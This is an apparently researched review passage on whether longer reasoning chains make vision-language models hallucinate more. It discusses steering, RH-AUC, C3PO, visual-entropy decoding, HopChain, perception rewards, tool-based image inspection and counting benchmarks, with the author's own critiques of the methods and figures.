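The third method, steering, changes the model's internal vectors. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged the vectors over long chains and over short chains and took the difference. They then added a small multiple of that difference while the model was writing:

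$$d^{\ell} = \bar{s}^{\,\ell}_{\text{long}} - \bar{s}^{\,\ell}_{\text{short}}, \qquad s^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = s^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ ranged from −0.15 to 0.15. For example, if one component of the vectors averages 3 in long chains and 1 in short ones, the difference is 2, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.15 raises that component by 0.3 and lengthens the chain. Setting it to −0.15 lowers the component by 0.3 and shortens the chain.

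As reasoning chains got longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell. The best length depended on the task. MathVista benefited from longer chains, while accuracy on MMHAL peaked with short or moderate ones. When the researchers left the chain empty, accuracy on both kinds of task fell below its level at normal lengths.

The result for empty chains doesn't fit the simplest reading of the paper's title, which is that every reasoning step weakens perception. If that were so, perception should be best with no chain. These models learned to answer after a chain, so their training may not have prepared them for an empty one.

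Steering may also change more than length. The long and short chains came from the benchmark's own questions, and models tend to write more about hard ones, so the direction may also carry difficulty or doubt. Shifting a model's vectors either way could itself lower accuracy, which would produce a peak in the middle even if length had no effect. The other two methods gave the same general pattern, so these problems probably don't fully explain it. However, those methods have side effects too, since a tight budget can cut off a necessary step and "Wait" can make a model doubt a right answer.

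The published steering curves cover at most 300 tokens on perception tasks and 600 on reasoning tasks, so they provide little evidence about chains of 10,000 tokens.

### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

Performance on reasoning and perception can peak at different reasoning lengths, so a test at a single length may favour one model by accident. Liu and colleagues therefore built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing benchmarks. Multiple-choice answers count as right or wrong. GPT-4o grades open answers to perception questions from 0 to 6, and any score below 3 counts as a hallucination. So "hallucination" here means a wrong answer about an image, including one where the model overlooked an object.

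Their summary score, RH-AUC, is the area under a curve. For each chain length $T$, they measure reasoning accuracy $R_T$ and perception accuracy $H_T$, rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1, and sort the $n$ points by reasoning accuracy. The area is then

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,\left(H_{i+1} + H_i\right).$$

Suppose a model has these results, in percent:

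| Chain length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | Rescaled reasoning | Rescaled perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 tokens | 52 | 64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 300 tokens | 56 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

The area between the first two points is 0.75/2 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.56, and between the last two it is 0.25/2 × (1 + 0) = 0.13, for a total of 0.69. The score is high because perception is still good at a length where the model has already made most of its reasoning gains.

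The table shows the published results for the 7-billion-parameter models. "RL" means reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training | Perception: accuracy | Perception: tokens | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: tokens | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then RL | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 457 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then RL | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 460 | 0.54 |
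| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 435 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | 451 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | 430 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 262 | 0.63 |

Three smaller models scored between 0.46 and 0.53. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models balance reasoning and perception better, and that the kind of training data matters more than the amount. MM-R1 was trained on 6,000 examples, while R1-OneVision was trained on more than 150,000 and scored lowest.

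But RH-AUC can be misleading. ThinkLite-VL was more accurate than OpenVLThinker on both kinds of question but had a lower RH-AUC. This can happen if the researchers rescaled each model's results separately, because the score then doesn't reflect the model's overall accuracy. Such rescaling would also give a steady improvement in perception the same score as a steady decline. For example, if reasoning accuracy rises evenly from 40 to 56 percent, RH-AUC would be 0.5 whether perception accuracy rises evenly from 56 to 64 percent or falls evenly from 64 to 56.

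The effects of training and chain length are also hard to separate in this table. Models with longer chains tended to have lower perception accuracy (I calculate a correlation of −0.71 across the six rows), but the two models with the longest chains are also the only two that had supervised fine-tuning.

### Chains against direct answers

Asking the same model for a chain or for an immediate answer avoids the problem of training, because the weights stay the same. Jin and colleagues did this with their 14 instruction-tuned models on 12 kinds of task, mostly with 200 questions each. These were the clearest average effects of writing a chain:

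| Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |

On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain from a chain, while smaller ones often gained little or did worse.

The losses on perception tasks aren't necessarily hallucinations. In the published counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven of the nine objects in the image, then stopped and answered 7. It didn't invent any objects. Tasks that involve locating objects also require a model to write coordinates in the expected format, which is a separate skill from finding the object.

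One of the 12 tasks tested hallucination, with 250 questions each from HallusionBench and POPE, but Jin and colleagues don't name it among the tasks where performance suffered. In their example, GPT-4.1 had to say whether two tiles in an optical illusion were the same colour. It wrote that the tiles looked different but that this was a famous illusion, and correctly answered that they were the same. The reasoning helped by bringing in outside knowledge, but it would have produced a wrong answer on an edited copy in which the tiles really did differ.

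The paper also compares reasoning-trained models with their original versions. Five open models improved only marginally on average, which the paper tentatively attributes to training that concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking improved consistently on reasoning tasks, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. The open models' weak results may therefore reflect their training more than any general limit of reasoning.

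### Do false statements carry over to the answer?

If longer chains do cause wrong answers, one possible reason is that the model invents something in the chain and then relies on it. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this in image descriptions by R1-OneVision and MM-Eureka. They used CHAIR, the test for invented objects, to check the chain and the final description separately. Most final descriptions contained an invented object when the chain did, a higher rate than for the base model, but almost none did when the chain had no invented objects.

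Fang and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but they only sorted existing outputs. A cluttered photograph could cause errors in both the chain and the description, even if neither influenced the other. Editing the chain is a better test. Uppaal and colleagues' repair had mixed results, which suggests that false statements affect some answers but don't determine all of them.

The remedy in *Seeing Through the Chain*, called C3PO, has two stages. In the first, a program removes the 10 percent of tokens in each chain that it rates least informative, mostly function words and transitions. The model then trains on its own shortened chains. In the second, Qwen3-VL-30B corrects the chains, and the model learns to prefer the corrected versions. For a corrected chain $z^+$ and a faulty one $z^-$, the main part of the training loss is

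$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(z^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p(z^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^-)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed earlier copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If the model doubles the probability of the corrected chain and halves that of the faulty one, it falls to 0.626.

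The faulty chains include the model's ordinary output and two kinds of deliberately bad output. The researchers produce one kind by hiding 30 percent of the image and the other by instructing the model to make up plausible details.

Because the researchers also tested the first stage alone, the results help separate shorter chains from more accurate ones. The table gives the percentage of 300 descriptions with an invented object:

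| Model | Original | Shortened chains only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 41.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 |
| Average | 40.0 | 39.4 | 36.7 |

Shortening the chains made little difference on average and made R1-OneVision worse. Most of the improvement came from the second stage. But the two stages contributed about equally to reducing the average share of sentences that contradict human annotations, which fell from 32.8 to 31.2 percent after the first stage and to 29.7 percent after the second. The shortening removed only a tenth of the words, so these results don't rule out an effect from much shorter chains. Several of the trained models wrote more detailed descriptions than before while inventing less, so more text doesn't necessarily lead to more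 hallucination.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for shortening reasoning chains. It treats a good chain as one that keeps information about the answer and discards the rest of the input. The proof assumes that the deleted words add no information about the answer once the other words are known. If that holds, deleting them is harmless by definition, so the theorem provides no independent evidence for the assumption.

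### Divergent thinking

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, also found that errors in the chain are correlated with errors in the answer. For R1-OneVision, the correlation between the two hallucination rates was above 0.96. The researchers then examined which parts of the chain the errors came from.

GPT-5 divided the chains into normal segments and segments that relied on association, which the paper calls divergent thinking. Three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. On the umbrella chart, "Tuesday's bar is at 45" would be normal, while "Tuesday was probably rainy, so the shop must have run out by Wednesday" would be divergent. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in the divergent segments. This suggests that a short chain with one guess could be more prone to hallucination than a long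 chain of plain readings.

However, the two labels may overlap. Lack of support in the image is part of what makes a statement look like an association, so annotators may have labeled some segments divergent for containing invented content.

To find such steps automatically, Ma and colleagues use a score called visual entropy. The model's output layer can convert the vector of each visual token into word probabilities. For a word $y$ and $m$ visual tokens, with $p_i(y)$ as the probability of the word at token $i$, the score is

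$$E(y) = -\frac{1}{\log m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y) \log p_i(y).$$

The paper says the score $E$ lies between 0 and 1. That requires the probabilities for a word to add up to one across the visual tokens, which the definition doesn't ensure, so the researchers presumably rescale them. With four visual tokens and rescaled values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the word is tied to one place in the image and $E$ is 0.12. If all four values are 0.25, the word isn't tied to any particular place and $E$ is 1.

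When the score exceeds 0.5, the software multiplies the probability of each candidate word by $e^{-0.75E}$. Suppose "Friday" has a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1, while "Thursday" has a probability of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.12. Their weights become 0.24 and 0.37, so "Thursday" overtakes "Friday". The correction can reduce a word's weight by at most about half, so it can't overturn a strong language prior.

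The method lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 23.2 to 15.8 percent for R1-OneVision, from 22.0 to 15.4 for PixelReasoner-7B and from 23.8 to 16.0 for GRIT-3B. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell as well, so the models weren't simply naming fewer objects. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose by 2.0 to 3.1 points, and MathVista scores rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. (R1-OneVision's starting rate was 36.7 percent in *Seeing Through the Chain*, so results from the two papers aren't comparable.)

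Ma and colleagues also varied which steps the correction applied to in PixelReasoner-7B. Correcting only high-entropy steps lowered the rate of descriptions with an invented object to 15.4 percent, while correcting only the other steps left it at 21.8 percent. They take this as support for their account, but a penalty that grows with entropy will change less where entropy is low. There is still a practical reason to apply the correction selectively, because applying it everywhere gave a rate of 16.1 percent and lowered the MathVista score from 62.6 to 61.4.

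### Separating training, length and difficulty

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests language models with text-only prompts about things that don't exist, found that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B even hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one. This suggests that something about how reasoning models are trained, and not just how long they reason, makes them hallucinate more. This has yet to be tested with images.

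Studies that switch reasoning on and off in VLMs have had mixed results. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which also found that longer chains did not help models count blocks, compared 12 open models in both modes. With reasoning on, average accuracy fell by 8.9 points on judging an object's volume and by 7.4 points on counting visible floors. Eight of the 12 models did worse on volume and two did better. By contrast, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues found that reasoning improved every model they compared on all three levels of their photograph puzzles, including the level that tests perception most directly. GPT-5 gained relatively little when its reasoning setting was raised from low to high.

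A correlation between long chains and errors within a single model doesn't show that length causes the errors either, because hard questions can cause both. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) avoids this problem by generating eight chains for each question and comparing those that show some behaviour, such as acknowledging uncertainty, with those that don't. The same approach could compare long and short chains for the same image. The study also found that, on reasoning-heavy benchmarks, reasoning-trained models recovered from failures 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as instruction-tuned ones.

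Caldarella and colleagues come closest to this kind of test for length, since they track the model's answer within a single chain of reasoning. Models made new visual errors that led them to abandon right answers, which shows that additional steps can do harm. However, VL-Rethinker's full chains left its overall accuracy on MMStar almost unchanged.

### When no answer counts as a wrong one

A missing answer can also look like a failure of perception. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, gave 1,000 adversarial POPE questions to the instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The instruction-tuned version scored 87.4 percent and the reasoning-trained version 71.0 percent. But the reasoning-trained version gave no clear answer to 22.1 percent of the questions, and it was right on 91.1 percent of those it did answer.

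It also claimed to see an absent object less often, 34 times compared with 51, but it answered fewer questions. Of the 1,000 questions, 500 were about absent objects, and the model left 31.4 percent of those undecided. It was wrong on 9.9 percent of the roughly 343 it answered, while the instruction-tuned version answered all 500 and was wrong on 10.2 percent. The two versions invented objects at nearly the same rate when they answered, so the lower count doesn't show that reasoning reduced hallucination.

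Not all reasoning-trained models have this problem. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking left only about 1 percent of the questions undecided and scored 86.4 percent. Singal used greedy decoding throughout, which may have made it harder for Qwen3-VL to reach an answer.

### Evidence from larger models

The strongest evidence that reasoning adds hallucination comes from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 reasoning models, including much larger ones, on 1,340 questions about images and videos. People checked the steps needed to answer each question, and a judge model compared each model's reasoning with those steps. For five models, they measured how the hallucination rate varied with relative length, the length of the model's reasoning divided by that of the reference solution. Dividing by the reference length partly corrects for hard questions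 needing longer reasoning.

The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Model | Perception hallucinations | Reasoning hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

All the correlations between length and hallucination are positive but weak. At the largest, 0.23, length accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in reasoning hallucinations. For perception hallucinations, it accounts for at most 1.4 percent. Length may matter more in particular chains, since a linear correlation would miss much of a pattern in which hallucinations rise with length and then fall. The judge, Qwen3-32B, received only text, so it could compare a statement with the reference steps but couldn't check it against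 the image.

Some differences between reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models persist at larger sizes. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) examined whether models that reflect on an answer go back to the image or rely on their earlier text. On its main measure, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60.0 percent and the reasoning-trained version scored 31.8 percent. This gap was slightly larger than the one between the 8-billion-parameter versions. For Kimi-VL-A3B, the gap was only 4.4 points.

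The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. Among the 14 models tested in *MMR-Life* (2026), a benchmark of questions about several real-life images, those that wrote more tended to score higher. However, raising individual models' reasoning budgets improved their scores on analogies but not on inductive questions, which ask for a general rule.

*HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in two Claude models. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7 to 1.7 percent on perceptual questions but rose from 20.1 to 25.2 percent on causal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The perceptual questions can be answered by carefully reading the supplied context, so these results may be weak evidence about how models read photographs. The causal questions ask what would happen next, and *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances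 to invent the intermediate states.

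## Making a model look at the image again

Longer reasoning gives a model more text but no new evidence from the image. Tian and colleagues got small gains by inserting another copy of the image partway through the reasoning. Two other approaches go further, either training the model to use its existing visual tokens at more steps or giving it tools to create new ones by cropping, enlarging or marking the image. Training may be enough if a model skips Wednesday's bar on the umbrella chart, but if the vision encoder has blurred the top of the bar, the model needs another view of it.

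### Questions that need several looks

Wang and colleagues argue that typical training questions rarely require a model to use the image throughout its reasoning. HopChain therefore generates questions in which the result of one step determines where to look next. Each question combines two kinds of hop. In one, the model moves to a new object that it can identify only from earlier results. In the other, it switches between reading a single object and comparing or counting several.

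Qwen3-VL-235B first lists the kinds of object in an image, and a segmentation model, SAM3, outlines each object. Qwen then writes a question that links three to six of these objects and whose answer is a number. Four people solve the question independently, and it stays in the data only if they all get the same answer. Finally, a weaker model tries each question eight times, and the researchers discard the questions it always gets right.

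One published example uses an infographic about censorship in libraries:

1. Count the letters after the slash in a web address. There are 6.
2. Find the 6 percent segment in a ring chart. It is red.
3. Check whether the book in a drawing has a cover of the same colour. It does.
4. Find the building drawn in that colour and read its percentage, 16.
5. Add the percentage for databases, 18, to get 34.
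6. Return to the ring chart, find the percentage closest to 34, which is 32, and subtract the 6 from the first step. The answer is 26.

A program can easily check the final number, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model usually needs correct intermediate steps to reach it. But a model that misreads the databases figure as 17 still earns the full reward, because it gets 33 instead of 34 and the closest percentage is 32 either way. Another published question requires counting a toy sheep's eyes, a doll's eyes and the letters in a word, then combining the counts in a formula. Answering it takes many looks at the image, but most of them don't depend on each other.

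Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on mathematics questions alone, and again on the same questions plus 6,000 to 8,000 of the new ones. The new questions raised the scores of both models on 20 of 24 benchmarks. Averaged over all 24, the gain was 1.3 points for the 35-billion-parameter model and 1.0 for the 397-billion-parameter model. The table shows some of the scores:

| Benchmark | 35B: without | 35B: with | 397B: without | 397B: with |
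|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA (multimodal reasoning) | 53.0 | 58.0 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| CharXiv (charts from papers) | 69.0 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| RealWorldQA (photographs) | 78.2 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| MMStar (broad multiple choice) | 78.5 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 66.6 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 67.9 |

Practice at looking several times helped with charts but made almost no difference on misleading images.

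Any varied set of visual questions might have given better results than mathematics alone, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the chain of hops matters by shortening the questions for the smaller model. Its average on five benchmarks was 70.4 with the full questions, 66.7 with only the second half of each and 64.3 with only the last hop. But the published scores also give an average of 68.5 without any of the new questions, so adding the shortened questions lowered the average.

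One possible reason is that the last hop by itself can be very easy, such as reading one segment and subtracting 6. Questions that a model always answers correctly only take up training steps that other questions could have used. The drop to 64.3 therefore probably overstates how much the chain itself contributes. The score with the full questions is 1.9 points higher than with no new questions.

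Wang and colleagues also report gains of more than 50 points on the larger model's longest responses. But they grouped responses by length, so the two versions' longest responses may have been to different questions. The method also can't use images without separable objects, because it starts from outlines of individual objects.

### Rewarding perception during the chain

HopChain's reward still depends only on the final number. Tian and colleagues added a reward for retaining information from the image, which they test with true and false statements that GPT-5 wrote about each image. After the model writes a chain, the software cuts it at 20 random points, called visual anchors. At each one, it appends a statement and asks the model whether it is true. The model's answers don't become part of the chain, so training favours chains that leave the model able to report what is in the image.

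If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgement at anchor $k$ and 0 for a wrong one, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T},$$

where $a_k$ is the position of the anchor and $T$ the length of the chain. Late anchors get more weight because perception tends to get worse as the chain grows. With three anchors at 20, 50 and 90 percent of the chain, the weights are 1.35, 2.12 and 3.86. A model that misjudges only the last statement gets 0.47, and one that misjudges only the first gets 0.82.

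Training adds a tenth of this score to the usual reward, but only if the final answer is right. Without that condition, a model could get the perception reward by writing trivially short chains. Even a tenth can have a large effect, because the algorithm divides the differences between the rewards for a question's five responses by the spread within the group. If all five are right and correctly formatted, the perception reward alone determines which of them become more likely.

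Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 40.1 to 51.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks and from 55.6 to 63.1 percent on four general ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced part of that gain, so Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of the anchors by varying the number of anchors from 0 (ordinary reinforcement learning) to 20. Average accuracy rose quickly at first and levelled off at around 20. The trained model also beat Vision-R1-7B by 2.0 points on the mathematics benchmarks and 3.2 points on the general ones, but the two models differ in more than the anchors.

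Unlike HopChain, this method clearly improved the score on HallusionBench, from 50.0 to 57.4 percent. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, since both HallusionBench and the anchors use yes-or-no questions. The method also depends on GPT-5 interpreting the image correctly. If GPT-5 labels a true statement as false, training rewards the model for giving the same wrong answer.

### How a model inspects an image with code

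A model with tools can write a short program while reasoning. Separate software runs the program and adds the output to the model's input, as ordinary text if it is a number. If the program creates an image, the model has to open the file, and the vision encoder then turns the image into new visual tokens.

Enlarging an image spreads the same detail over more tokens. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, an image of 412 by 409 pixels takes up about 215 tokens, while making each side four times as long raises that to about 3,440. A crop can magnify one region by the same amount without using tokens for the rest of the image. As with visual replay, the language model can use the question when it processes the new tokens.

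Measuring pixels bypasses the encoder altogether. Suppose the line for 40 on the umbrella chart lies in pixel row 300 and the line for 50 in row 200. If a program finds the top edge of Tuesday's bar in row 250, the value is

$$40 + 10 \cdot \frac{300 - 250}{300 - 200} = 45.$$

The program gets the arithmetic right every time, but the model still has to tell it which edge to measure.

### Inspecting scientific images

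Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026) gave models these tools for 161 questions about scientific images. The questions come from VIALS, a benchmark by the company Handshake AI. Each model answered every question three times, and a question counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, solving 103 questions (64 percent), two more than GPT-6 Astra.

More inspection didn't reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent to its 59 percent. This doesn't show that tools are useless, because the comparison is between different models, and a model that reads an image well the first time needs less further inspection.

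Requiring three right answers also shows how much results vary between runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45 percent every time, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore right in some runs and wrong in others on roughly 30 percent of the questions, compared with about 12 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

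Artificial Analysis also published step-by-step records of some attempts. One question includes an image of a gel, a material in which proteins separate by mass, with a vertical scale in kilodaltons (kDa). An arrow leads from the printed number 22 to a faint spot, and the model must estimate the mass range of the protein there. The right answer is 40 to 50 kDa.

GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked at the result and answered correctly, in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It cropped the area around the spot, increased the contrast and drew reference lines, then used the known masses on the scale to calculate these values:

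| Feature | Pixel row | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172 | 48.7 kDa |

It then gave the right range.

Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but answered 50 to 70 kDa. It drew grids and guide lines and labelled individual pixels. In its last annotated view, it circled the printed number and the tip of the arrow, and the tip lay on its guide line for 50 kDa. It cited the number and the arrow as the reason for its answer. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok relied on this annotation instead of the spot.

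Grok's measurement was nearly right. According to Claude Sonnet 5.5's values, the tip lies about one pixel below the 50 kDa level. Measuring the tip more precisely might have moved the answer into the right range, but only by luck, because the question was about the spot a few pixels further down. Twenty views of the image didn't help because Grok kept checking the wrong feature.

### Numbering shapes to count them

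Enlarging an image also doesn't help a model that loses track of what it has already counted. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbering the objects helps. They drew 200 scenes with an average of 19 shapes each and asked how many shapes belonged to one class, such as parallelograms. They also made a second version of each scene with a number printed above every shape.

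On the scenes without numbers, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct total number of shapes 96.5 percent of the time. When it saw a single shape cut out of a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to the class 95.9 percent of the time. But it correctly counted the shapes in the class in only 72.0 percent of scenes. Chen and colleagues conclude that most counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes.

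That doesn't follow from these figures. If the model judged each of 19 shapes correctly 95.9 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge all of them correctly in only about 45 percent of scenes. Many shapes are probably easier to judge, since a circle is hard to mistake for a parallelogram. But a scene contains about three shapes of the requested class on average, and errors on those alone would make roughly one count in eight wrong.

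The numbered scenes are better evidence that models lose track. All five models improved by 6.0 to 17.5 points. In one response to a scene without numbers, GPT-5.4 mini described shapes by vague positions, such as "on the left side", and counted one ellipse twice. When the shapes had numbers, it listed the ellipses by number and got the total right.

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL-30B gained about 17 points, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7 gained only about 6. Gemini often didn't need the help, because it numbered the shapes itself in 52 percent of its responses to the original scenes and went through them by row or column in another 31.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 still made more than three quarters as many errors as before, so losing track can't be its only problem.

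The type of mark matters too. On average, numbers raised counting accuracy by 11.3 points and grey shading by 1.7, while grid lines lowered it by 4.1. In a separate task, models had to put several clock faces in order of time. Average accuracy was 23.9 percent without numerals on the dials, 31.8 percent with four and 38.0 percent with all twelve. Claude Opus 4.7 also read 28.6 percent of individual clocks correctly with numerals and 10.6 percent without, so the numerals helped it read the clocks as well as keep track of them.

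In these tests, the program that drew the scenes also placed the marks. A model that adds its own marks has to find every object first, and it could skip one or number it twice. Chen and colleagues therefore gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 written rules for choosing marks, example images and a script for drawing them. They tested the agent on 100 questions about street maps.

Accuracy rose from 63.7 to 70.1 percent on the 41 questions where the agent used numbers, and stayed at 86.0 percent on the 43 where it drew nothing. Over all 100 questions, it rose from 76.1 to 80.3 percent. The improvement is encouraging, but a difference of about four questions could easily be chance.

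### Tools on everyday scenes

Some questions are hard even when every relevant object is in plain view. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026 by the companies Scale AI and Elorian, tests models on what a scene implies, such as what just happened or whether something would fit. It has 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with videos. Models answer in their own words, and an answer must meet every criterion on a list.

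People scored 93.1 percent, and the best of the 25 models tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 percent, so few of the questions can be answered from their text alone.

In one photograph from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a long library shelf has gaps between its books. Two more white books would fit, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered that they wouldn't in all three attempts. In another picture, the wind is blowing a flag towards the camera. All three models answered every time that the wind was blowing from right to left.

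The researchers also tested four models on 388 of the tasks using agent software, which let the models inspect the images and videos with tools. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8 to 51.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2 to 57.7 percent. Two models in OpenAI's Codex gained 4.9 and 7.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the best result, 59.3 percent.

The table shows the number of failures by cause, added up over the four combinations:

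| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed a decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Confused overlap in the picture with position in depth | 102 | 101 |
| All causes | 944 | 759 |

A closer look can reveal a missed cue, but it didn't reduce depth errors. According to the paper, this is because zooming in on a flat image can't recover depth. That explanation is incomplete, since people answer 94.1 percent of the image questions correctly from the same flat images. The images must therefore contain enough clues, which the models fail to interpret.

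The gains may not come entirely from the tools, because the models also reasoned at greater length in Claude Code. They wrote more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per task, at least 12 times as many as in their single answers. But more reasoning without tools had mixed effects. On questions about what happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 48 percent at medium reasoning effort to 64 percent at high, then fell to 50 percent at the next level.

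Failed runs with tools took a median of 81 steps, compared with 67 for successful ones, perhaps because harder questions take more steps. But the researchers also found cases in which long inspection led to an error. The agent first read the image correctly, then abandoned that reading as it kept analysing the image.

### What the strongest models now get right

By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had moved to the top of the *Humanity's Sixth Sense* leaderboard with 55.4 percent, according to Scale Labs. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than each score's margin of error of about four points, and both models still score far below humans.

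Some older failures have largely disappeared. GPT-6.1 can follow a ball under identical cups, which no off-the-shelf model tested in March could do. Models can also now reliably count a moderate number of simple objects, at least in clean drawings. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right total in all 130 of Chen and colleagues' scenes with up to 20 shapes, but in only one of the three with more than 40.

The best models still get a few elementary questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images and some with text alone. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly in a single try.

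The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The average for the five best models fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the highest score, 92.4 percent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures probably understate the models' reliability on simple questions in general, because each group started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed.

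Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols.
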